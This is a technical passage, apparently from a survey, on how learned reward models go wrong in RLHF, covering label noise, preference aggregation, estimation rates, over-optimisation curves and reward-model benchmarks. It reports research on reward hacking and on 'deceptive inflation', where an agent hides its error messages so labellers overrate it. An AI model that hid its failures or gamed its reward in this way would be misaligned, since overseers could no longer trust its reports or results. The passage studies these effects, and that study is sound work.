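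The choice of outputs to compare can also change the reward learned from the labels. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the winner and loser are drawn independently from separate distributions, the Bradley–Terry reward of a response is the logarithm of a ratio, its probability as a winner divided by its probability as a loser. Suppose a developer draws four responses, labels the best one the winner, and uses an independent fifth draw as the loser. For a response better than a share F of all responses, the ratio is 4F³, so the learned reward is log 4 + 3 log F. The median response scores −0.69, one at the 90th percentile 1.07, and one at the 99th percentile 1.36. The gap between the 90th and 99th percentiles is 0.29 regardless of how much better the higher-ranked response really is.

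*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies designs of this kind and identifies two whose learned reward keeps the true order of responses. Keeping that order isn't enough to rank policies correctly, as the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 showed.

### Why the largest error stays large

Comparisons provide very little information about the size of a large reward difference. The Bradley–Terry model implies a difference of 5.0 if labellers prefer one response 99.33 per cent of the time, and about 6.4 if they prefer it 99.83 per cent of the time. A change of half a percentage point in the preference rate therefore changes the implied difference by 1.4. In 200 comparisons, the preferred response would win every time with probability 0.26 at the lower rate and 0.71 at the higher one, so winning all 200 does little to distinguish the two rates. Such a result also gives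 no finite best estimate of the reward difference, because a larger difference always fits it better.

For n labels of one pair with preference probability p, the standard error of the inferred reward difference is roughly 1/√(n · p(1 − p)). Reducing it to 0.1 takes 400 labels when the responses are equally good, about 15,000 when the true difference is 5.0, and about 59,000 when it is 6.4. Real datasets seldom have more than a few labels per pair, and generalising from other pairs doesn't limit the largest error.

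This matters little for choosing between the two responses, since everyone can see which is better, but it matters more for comparing policies. If one policy gives the terrible response 10 per cent of the time and another never does, an error of 1.4 in that response's score shifts the gap between the policies' average scores by 0.14.

### Random mistakes

Labellers sometimes click the wrong button. Suppose this flips 10 per cent of labels at random, and that without flips they would prefer response A to response B 90 per cent of the time. We then see A win with probability

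0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The inferred reward difference falls from 2.20 to 1.52. More labels only make the estimate of 1.52 more precise.

Random label flips leave A ahead of B as long as fewer than half the labels flip, but they shrink large differences proportionally more than small ones. With 10 per cent flips, a difference of 0.2 shrinks by a fifth, while a difference of 5.0 shrinks by more than half, to 2.14. No difference can appear larger than 2.20, because the worse option is still labelled as preferred at least 10 per cent of the time.

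This can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a reward model learns each response's score from comparisons with one standard response, whose reward is 0. Policy π always gives a response worth 2.20. Policy μ gives a response worth 5.0 half the time and the standard response otherwise, so its true return is 2.50. With the flipped labels, the learned returns are 1.52 for π and 1.07 for μ, so π looks better even though its true return is lower.

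Inattention causes a different distortion. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the reward difference by the labeller's level of attention before applying the logistic function. At half attention, a difference of 2.20 looks like 1.10, and A wins only 75 per cent of the time. If attention were the same for every prompt, this would rescale the reward without changing the order of policies. But people may well skim long or technical responses, and scaling that varies between prompts can reverse the order of policies. Repeating the comparison is also inefficient, because for small reward differences the information in a label is proportional to the square of attention. At a tenth of the attention, it takes about a hundred times as many labels to get the same information.

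If a developer knows the flip rate ρ, the correction is simple:

p = (observed share − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ)

In the example, (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 recovers the original 0.9. The error rate is usually unknown, and it varies from one comparison to another. Labelers are consistent when one answer ignores an explicit instruction, but not when both answers are reasonable and have different strengths.

Pan and colleagues use a network to predict, for each response, how likely it is to be labeled bad if it is good, or good if it is bad. They adjust these predictions until the corrected labels resemble a small set of clean labels on similar responses. They then train the reward model with a loss that, on average, equals the loss on clean labels if the predicted error rates are right.

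They tested the method on three public datasets. In each, they turned ratings of single responses into yes-or-no labels, kept 5 per cent of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest at simulated rates. The table gives R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model predicts worse than the average label would.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
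|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best alternative without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best alternative with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM beat all 20 alternatives on R², but on each dataset the best method without clean labels achieved at least three quarters of CleanRM's improvement over uncorrected training. The gains carried over to policies. The language model Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 on the safety test HarmBench after training with the corrected reward model and 0.665 with the uncorrected one.

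The flips were simulated from another model's predictions, so they may be easier to learn than real mistakes. The method also treats the original ratings as correct, and it doesn't yet handle comparisons of two responses.

### Labellers who answer a different question

Some labels are wrong in a consistent direction because labellers don't judge what the reward model's training method assumes they judge. Skalse and Abate raise the same concern about learning rewards from demonstrations, where a wrong assumption about how people act can lead to a wrong reward.

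Developers usually assume that when people compare short clips of a robot, they judge each clip by its total reward. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found that regret, meaning how much worse the robot did in the clip than it could have done from its starting point, predicts people's choices better than total reward does.

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step until it arrives. In one three-step clip, it starts ten steps away and walks straight there. Its summed reward is −3, but its regret is 0 because it wasted no steps. In a second three-step clip, it starts one step away, waits for a step and then arrives. Its summed reward is −2, but its regret is 1 because it wasted a step. Someone who judges by summed reward prefers the second clip, while someone who judges by regret prefers the first.

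If a developer fits summed rewards to regret-based labels, the reward model learns a score of 0 for each step towards the destination and −1 for each wait. These scores equal the true reward plus potential shaping, with the best achievable return from each location as the potential, so they rank all policies correctly even though they look very different from the true reward.

That depends on learning the scores exactly. A reward model that sees only the robot's location can represent a penalty of 1 per step, but not a score that depends on which way the robot moved. If all clips are equally long, the labels also can't determine a constant added to every step's score. If every score is 1.5 too high, waiting earns 0.5 per step and the robot does best by never arriving. For single responses to a prompt, comparing regret gives the same result as comparing reward, because a response's regret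 is the best available reward minus its own, and the best reward cancels.

Labellers may also see only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that a labeller judges an output by the average reward of everything that could have produced what the labeller saw. Their example is an AI agent that installs software while the labeller reads its log.

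Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. In the labelled data, 90 per cent of clean logs come from successes and the rest from failures with hidden error messages. The labeller can't tell them apart, so he or she values every clean log at 0.9. This is right on average, because it is 0.1 too low for nine clean logs in ten and 0.9 too high for the tenth. But suppose one agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time and shows its errors, while another succeeds 50 per cent of the time and hides them. Their learned returns are 0.54 and 0.90, so the reward model ranks the worse agent higher.

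Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which an agent gives up some true reward to make its good work more visible. More labels don't help with either problem, because every labeller sees the same clean log. A similar error remains when the reward learner itself can't see the full state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the reward error by a sum of terms, including one for the learner's mistaken beliefs that extra labels do not directly reduce.

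Labellers can also disagree for reasons that nobody recorded. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers value response A 2 points above response B, and the other 40 per cent value it 4 points below, so that B is better by 0.4 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the larger group chooses A 88 per cent of the time and the smaller group 2 per cent of the time. A therefore wins 53.6 per cent of all comparisons, and the learned reward for A is 0.14 higher than for B. This happens because the logistic function compresses large differences in value, so the minority's strong preference for B counts for less than it should.

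Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, the sum of their win rates against all the others. Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time and C 55 per cent of the time, while B beats C 90 per cent of the time. A's count is 1.15 and B's is 1.30, so the best-fitting reward model ranks B above A and gives A only a 45 per cent chance of beating B, even though most people prefer A.

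Some researchers suggest learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign that people may disagree about the response. In their experiments, this made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. Disagreement can also produce cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that no reward model can represent a cycle, because A would need a higher score than itself.

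### How fast the error shrinks

If the labels do follow the Bradley–Terry model, more of them bring the learned reward closer to the true one. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao study a reward that is a weighted sum of m known features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error in the learned reward differences, taken over the labelled pairs, is at most about

(C/κ) · √[(m + log(1/δ)) / n], with κ = 1 / (2 + e^R + e^−R)

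where n is the number of labels, C is an unspecified constant and R limits the size of the rewards. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. The factor κ is p(1 − p) for a pair whose rewards differ by R, so one-sided comparisons weaken this bound just as they weakened the estimate for a single pair. The language model LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, according to Liu, Shi and Sun. With a million labels, the square root is then about 0.064. Dividing by κ turns it into 0.33 when R = 1 and 9.6 when R = 5.

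The bound applies to an average over the labelled pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao give an example with four actions in which a policy that chooses the action with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for any number of labels above one, because the data cover some actions too poorly.

Neural networks don't need a fixed list of features, but their guarantees are weaker. Luo and colleagues (2025) prove that the squared error falls roughly like n^(−q/(m + 2q)), where m is now the number of inputs and q measures the smoothness of the true reward. With ten inputs and q = 2, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the squared error takes 128 times as many labels. Text has far more than ten inputs, but Li and colleagues show that the rate depends on the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary, which may be much smaller.

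These rates apply to estimating the size of rewards, but the order of rewards can become clear with far fewer labels. If labellers prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 labels is wrong with probability 0.02, and the majority of 401 with probability 0.00002. The reward difference is 0.41, and its estimate still has a standard error of 0.10 with 401 labels. Chen and Tan prove a similar result for choosing the best action in each state. Under their method, regret falls exponentially in the number of labels divided by a measure of difficulty, which depends on how much worse each action is than the best one.

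Luo and colleagues likewise find that clear preferences speed up learning. Without any assumption about clarity, their bound on regret is proportional to the cube root of the squared error. When the best action is always clearly ahead, the bound approaches the squared error. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.01 then gives a bound of about 0.01 instead of 0.22. In their simulations, regret rose as they made more labels ambiguous.

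The labels also have to connect the responses that the developer cares about. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of these, UltraFeedback. The models trained on two safety datasets were 74.0 and 74.8 per cent accurate, compared with 82.2 per cent for the model trained on UltraFeedback itself. The model trained on SHP reached 78.4 per cent, even though SHP had smaller reward differences than the safety datasets, because its comparisons were better connected to the test responses.

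### What more labels can't fix

More labels reduce estimation error but not approximation error. For example, if two responses have identical features but true rewards of 0 and 1, the reward model must give them the same score. The best shared score is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 for both responses no matter how many labels are collected.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, bound the regret when the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features. For training on a reward model, this mismatch adds a term to the bound that doesn't depend on the number of labels. For direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model, the extra term is multiplied by the KL penalty weight β, so a developer can shrink it by lowering β as the data grow. However, a smaller β increases the estimation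 error, so the method needs more labels to benefit.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on parameter estimation with no such constant. The bound doesn't contradict the example with identical features, because estimating a model's parameters more precisely doesn't expand the set of rewards it can represent.

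The Bradley–Terry assumption can also cause errors that more data won't remove, even when the model can assign any score to each response. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices among 16 items, once with preferences that followed Bradley–Terry and once with preferences that no set of scores could reproduce. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 0.028 in the first case and 0.066 in the second. In both cases, the scores approached the best Bradley–Terry fit.

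The best fit depends on how often each pair appears in the data. When the three pairings of A, B and C were equally common, the fit put B above A. If the pair A and B is ten times as common as each of the others, the fit gives A a 58 per cent chance of beating B and ranks A first. Two developers with the same labellers, the same kind of model and unlimited labels can therefore get reward models that rank responses A and B in opposite orders.

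## Experiments that optimise a learned reward while tracking the true one

A developer who trains on a learned reward normally can't see the true return. Researchers can track it in experiments where they pick a reward and treat it as the truth. They make an imperfect version of that reward, optimise policies on the imperfect version alone, and then score every policy with both. If the learned return keeps rising after the true return has begun to fall, the policy is over-optimised. Laidlaw and colleagues used this setup to test their χ² penalty.

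This design lets researchers change one thing at a time, such as the number of labels or the size of the reward model, and measure the effect on the true return. They can't use it to determine how soon a policy trained on human labels would get worse, because the stand-in for the true reward is either a simple formula or another learned model with its own errors.

### Falls in small environments

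Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used environments small enough to solve almost exactly, so that poor training could not explain a bad result. There were four kinds:

- Gridworld is a square grid of up to 14 by 14 cells, with two corners where the task ends.
- Cliff is a similar grid with a row of cells that the agent may slip into.
- RandomMDP has up to 512 states, with random probabilities of moving between them.
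- TreeMDP is a branching tree, up to nine levels deep, in which each action leads to a different branch.

For each environment they drew two random rewards, r and r′, and set some of the values to zero. They took r as the true reward and made ten imperfect versions by mixing in more and more of r′:

r̂ = (1 − t) · r + t · r′, with t between 0 and 1

These rewards are not learned from labels. They stand in for learned rewards of decreasing quality.

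Karwowski and colleagues then computed the policy that maximises r̂ plus a bonus for acting randomly. A large bonus gives an almost random policy, and shrinking it has much the same effect as training for longer. They repeated the experiment with a second way of varying the randomness. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases.

That share depends on the choice of environments and random rewards, so it is not an estimate for real reward models. Even if the true return never falls, r̂ may be harmful, because the return can rise throughout optimisation and still end far below its maximum.

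### Why the true return turns down

The visit distributions of all policies form a polytope, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. At least one of these deterministic policies always has the highest learned return.

In a simple example, one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, and their learned rewards are 0.8, 1 and 0. The possible policies form a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same response. Training starts in the middle, where the true return is 0.6, and moves in whichever direction raises the learned return fastest. At first, it shifts probability from C to A and B. When C's probability reaches zero, A has 44 per cent and B has 56 per cent, and the true return has risen to 0.889. Training is now on a side of the triangle and can only continue along it towards B, which raises the learned return from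 0.911 to 1 but lowers the true return to 0.8.

Both rewards rank C last and disagree only about A and B. Training moves away from C first because that raises the learned return fastest. Karwowski and colleagues prove that each time this kind of training hits a side and has to turn, the learned return rises more slowly per unit of distance moved. They expect real algorithms to follow roughly the same path.

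A small change in the learned reward can also make training end at a different response. If r′ is 0.6, 1.2 and 0 for the three responses, the learned reward is 1 − 0.4t for A and 0.8 + 0.4t for B. Training ends at A when t is below 0.25 and at B when t is above it, so the final true return drops from 1 to 0.8 at that threshold. The learned reward in the example corresponds to t = 0.5.

### Stopping before the fall

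Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a rule for when to stop optimising the learned reward. They measure the angle between the learned and true rewards after removing shaping and redistribution, as in a STARC distance. In the example, this angle is 22°.

The developer has to supply an upper limit θ on this angle. If training moves at an angle φ to the learned reward, and φ + θ is more than 90°, the move would lower the return under some true reward that the limit allows. In the example, φ is 0° at first and 79° along the side of the triangle. Since 79 + 22 is more than 90, training stops on reaching the side, with a true return of 0.889. In terms of returns, training stops before the step from π to π′ if

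(1 − γ)[Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π)] / ‖d^π′ − d^π‖ < sin θ · ‖r̂‖

where the double bars denote length and r̂ is the learned reward after the adjustment. A step is safe only if it gains enough learned return for the distance it covers.

The rule is cautious because it allows for every true reward within the limit. If the learned reward in the example had been exactly right, stopping at the side would have given a true return of 0.911, while carrying on would have given 1. A developer who could guarantee an angle below 11° would not have had to stop.

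In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. That is a large loss when fewer than a fifth of the cases had a fall to prevent. The guarantee also no longer holds if the true angle is larger than θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements. The rule also requires visit distributions, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

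### Best-of-N and rare responses

Best-of-N sampling makes over-optimisation easy to calculate, because N alone sets how hard the method optimises. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three responses whose true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The base policy produces each of the first two 49 per cent of the time and the worst 2 per cent. Suppose the reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the worst a score of 1. Best-of-N then returns the worst response whenever it is among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N.

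| Draws, N | Chance of returning the worst response | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.755 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.832 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.890 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 27.6% | 0.928 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 72.6% | 0.973 | 0.537 |
| 256 | 99.4% | 0.999 | 0.403 |

A few draws help because they are likely to include the best response. After four draws there is little left to gain, but the chance of drawing the overrated response keeps growing. From 19 draws onwards, best-of-N is worse than the base policy.

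The same thing happens with many responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if true rewards are normally distributed, even perfect selection from N draws gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations on average. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises the average gain from about 2.5 to 3.2 standard deviations, but makes a one-in-10,000 response almost ten times as likely to appear.

Huang and colleagues prove a bound on regret that contains both effects. Let C be the coverage value, 1 + χ², of a good comparison policy, and let ε² be the mean squared reward error under the base policy. For rewards between 0 and 1 and large enough N, the regret is at most about

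C/N + √(N · ε²)

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the risk that none of the N draws is good enough. The second is the risk of choosing an overrated draw. No response becomes more than N times as likely as under the base policy, so the mean squared error over the chosen responses is at most N · ε², and the average error is at most the square root of that.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.67 for 16 draws, 0.19 for 159 draws and 1.0 for 10,000 draws. No other number of draws gives a bound below 0.19. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems the regret of best-of-N can't shrink faster than ε^(2/3), however well the developer chooses N. Their pessimistic method achieves a rate proportional to ε, which would give a bound of about 0.03 in this example, again ignoring constants.

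Best-of-N matches the faster rate if the comparison policy makes no response much more likely than the base policy does. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers to a maths question are correct, and the comparison policy picks evenly among those. Each correct answer is then ten times as likely as under the base policy, and a few dozen draws are enough to find one.

This may explain why the pessimistic method had only a small advantage in many of Huang and colleagues' tests. With the language model Phi-3-Mini on primary-school maths problems and a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to the base policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the pessimistic method by 12.4 per cent. The comparison favours the pessimistic method,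 because they used the best penalty weight for that method but kept N fixed.

### Curves for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the experimental setup that most later work on language models follows. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and called it the gold reward model. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and optimised policies against them.

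They measured how far each policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the base policy. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 for 1,000 draws and only 10.0 for 60,000. Two simple formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it turns down. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 100 draws, best-of-N would need about 5 million draws to lose its whole gain, a far more gradual fall than in the three-response example. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

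Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less convincing at small distances, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, because with fewer than that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels raised the gold reward, but training four times on the same labels didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

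In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty didn't increase the gold reward at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Independent, normally distributed errors would not make the gold reward fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

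### Newer versions of the experiment

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of the number of labels more closely. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and learned ones with between 0.6 and 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each learned reward model, they found the N up to 8,192 that gave the highest gold reward. The gain at that peak grew in line with √log M, which rises by only 40 per cent over this range of M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost equally well, but both fitted far better than M or √M.

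The growth is slow because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. The labels can't help a policy find anything better than the best of those, and the expected maximum of 2M normal draws grows like √log M. The theory also suggests letting the KL divergence grow with log M, which for best-of-N means increasing N roughly in proportion to the number of labels. The experiments test the height of the peak but not this stopping point. The pattern was similar when noise reversed a third of the labels.

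Gao and colleagues also predicted what would happen if developers collected fresh labels and retrained the reward model several times during training. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k with the same α and β, the total gain is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The predicted peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The later rounds did much better than the first, in which the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. But the improvements shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The most reliable method trained the reward model on all the labels so far and restarted the policy from the base policy each round, whereas the prediction is for rounds that each continue from the last policy.

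Other work varies the method of optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preference labels without a separate reward model. It uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies soft best-of-N, which chooses randomly among the N draws but favours those with high scores. This method reduced over-optimisation when the reward model was weak.

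In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with small reward models, some trained on labels with 25 per cent noise. In some runs the gold reward rose and then fell, while in others it fell from the start, so the base policy was best. They also present a theorem that the true return under best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows.

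That theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose a response has a true reward of 1 if its learned score is between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles or in the top 0.001 per cent, and 0 otherwise. Picking the response with the highest learned score then gives a true return of 0.10 from one draw, 0.95 from 50, 0.10 from 10,000 and almost 1 from a million. The theorem's conclusion holds if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the learned score rises.

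All these experiments take a model's scores or judgements as the truth. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use texts that several people have rated. They predict the gain in human ratings from shifting probability towards texts with high learned scores. For a small KL divergence K, the gain is approximately

A√K + BK

where A is √2 times the correlation between learned scores and human ratings, multiplied by the standard deviation of the ratings. B depends on how ratings vary among texts with extreme scores. A correlation of 0.5 gives a gain of about 0.22 standard deviations at K = 0.1 if B is zero, and 0.17 if B is −0.5. Two reward models with the same correlation can therefore give different gains.

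Including B made the predictions more accurate on texts left out of the calculation. But the tests went only up to K = 0.1, and even best-of-2 sampling has a KL divergence of 0.19, so the tests don't show where human ratings would peak. When Choi and colleagues trained a language model and scored it with another reward model, the gain was about half the ideal one.

### Comparing an early checkpoint with a later one

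A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. The learned return usually rises throughout a run, so comparing two checkpoints by learned return nearly always favours the later one. The later checkpoint is better until the true return peaks but can be worse after that, and the learned return does not show when the peak occurs.

Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve shows how two points on either side of the peak compare. Subtracting the gain at d₁ from the gain at a larger distance d₂ gives

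R(d₂) − R(d₁) = (d₂ − d₁)[α − β(d₁ + d₂)]

This is positive only if the average of d₁ and d₂ is less than the value of d at the peak. If the peak comes at 148 draws, where d = 2, 1,000 draws are still better than 10, but 60,000 are worse. The curve for reinforcement learning falls a little more gently than it rises, so a later checkpoint can be slightly further past the peak and still be better than an earlier one.

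So a later checkpoint can be past the peak and still be better than an early one. Developers can't tell which is better from the KL divergence alone, because they need some measurements of the true reward to estimate α and β. Khalaf and colleagues also need such measurements to find the best N. *EvalStop* (2026) stops training runs when their scores on separate evaluations get worse. In a simulation, 98 per cent of the runs it stopped were over-optimised, but the method has not yet been tried on records of real training.

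The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues can also compare two checkpoints. If the later checkpoint's gain in learned return is large enough relative to the distance between their visit distributions, it is better under every true reward within angle θ of the learned one. This condition is easiest to meet early in training, because learned return rises fastest then. Two late checkpoints may fail the test even though the later one is better.

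Comparing checkpoints from different runs is riskier than comparing checkpoints within one run. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so equal KL divergences don't mean equal amounts of optimisation. Comparing learned rewards can also mislead. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), runs that periodically replaced the base policy in the KL penalty with the current policy reached learned rewards similar to those of ordinary runs, but significantly higher true rewards.

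Choosing the wrong checkpoint matters more if further training starts from it. When Wolf and colleagues continued from an over-optimised policy with a newly trained reward model, the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of the old and new policies' parameters helped on average, but the most over-optimised runs still didn't recover.

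## Studies of whether more accurate reward models train better policies

Developers usually choose a reward model before training begins, and many choose one with high ranking accuracy on a public benchmark. To test this practice, researchers score several reward models on a benchmark, train a policy with each one from the same starting point, and calculate the correlation between the benchmark scores and the quality of the trained policies. The closer the correlation is to 1, the better the benchmark predicts policy quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the policy it produces the "proxy gap".

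Each data point in a correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality requires at least one training run, so the studies are small. With 13 reward models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. The reward models also often share training data and base models, so they are less informative than the same number of unrelated models. The trained policies must also be evaluated, and if the evaluator is another reward model that overrates long answers, policies that learned to write long answers will look better than they are.

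### Picking responses and training policies

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering facts, maths, safety and three other areas. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25 per cent. They used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on these tests.

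The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
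| Same family, deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same family, different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built from Llama 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Calculated from the individual results, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is 0.72 over all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three that had reversed labels. The benchmark identifies terrible reward models, but among the decent ones, the highest scores went to those that suited this policy least. The nine in the top row produced policies within 1.2 points of each other, too close to rank. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so their results would not reveal a decline late in training.

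The three reward models built from Llama 8B Instruct were the best of the 17 at picking responses, but training with them barely improved the policy. They picked from responses written by PPO's starting policy, so they evidently worked well on its early outputs. The poor training results must come from something that affects training but not picking, such as the size of the differences between scores or the new kinds of response that appear as the policy changes.

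### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, are the usual way to train a language model on a reward. In the simplest version, each response has a number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Training on one prompt changes the logit of response y at the rate

π(y) · [r̂(y) − average of r̂ under π]

A response's logit rises when its score beats the policy's current average, and the factor π(y) makes common responses move faster than rare ones.

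If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to say, every bracket is close to zero and training hardly moves, even if the scores are in perfect order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a version of this for language models. They define reward variance as the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own responses, averaged over prompts, and show that the time it takes to raise the return by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

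(reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. They also prove that, for policies with a separate logit for each response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but scores one good response far above the rest.

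To test this, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B, using the open reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of prompts for which the labelled responses came from Pythia. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave it an accuracy of 100 per cent but a variance of 0.111. The other five had variances from 0.314 to 0.630 on the same scale.

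After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28 on Pythia's own responses and −0.51 on responses from other models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned rewards raised true reward more than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from ArmoRM and could reverse.

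The negative correlations depend heavily on the sixth reward model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to train policies slowly. They note that accuracy can correlate differently with the gain in other sets of reward models. Variance and accuracy on Pythia's own responses rank the five ordinary reward models in the same order, so those five can't show which of the two matters.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give very different scores to the likely responses of one language model and similar scores to those of another. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama families, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised the learned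 reward most, but the true reward did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate.

Low variance doesn't matter in the same way when a developer compares finished policies, because shrinking all the scores in proportion keeps the policies in order and shrinks the sampling noise equally. Shrinking some scores more than others can reverse the order of the policies even with perfect ranking accuracy, as the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 showed. Best-of-N sampling only needs the reward model to put responses in the right order, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This helps explain the correlation of 0.87 in the best-of-16 test, because picking the best of four responses on a benchmark is nearly the same task as picking the best of sixteen.

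### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

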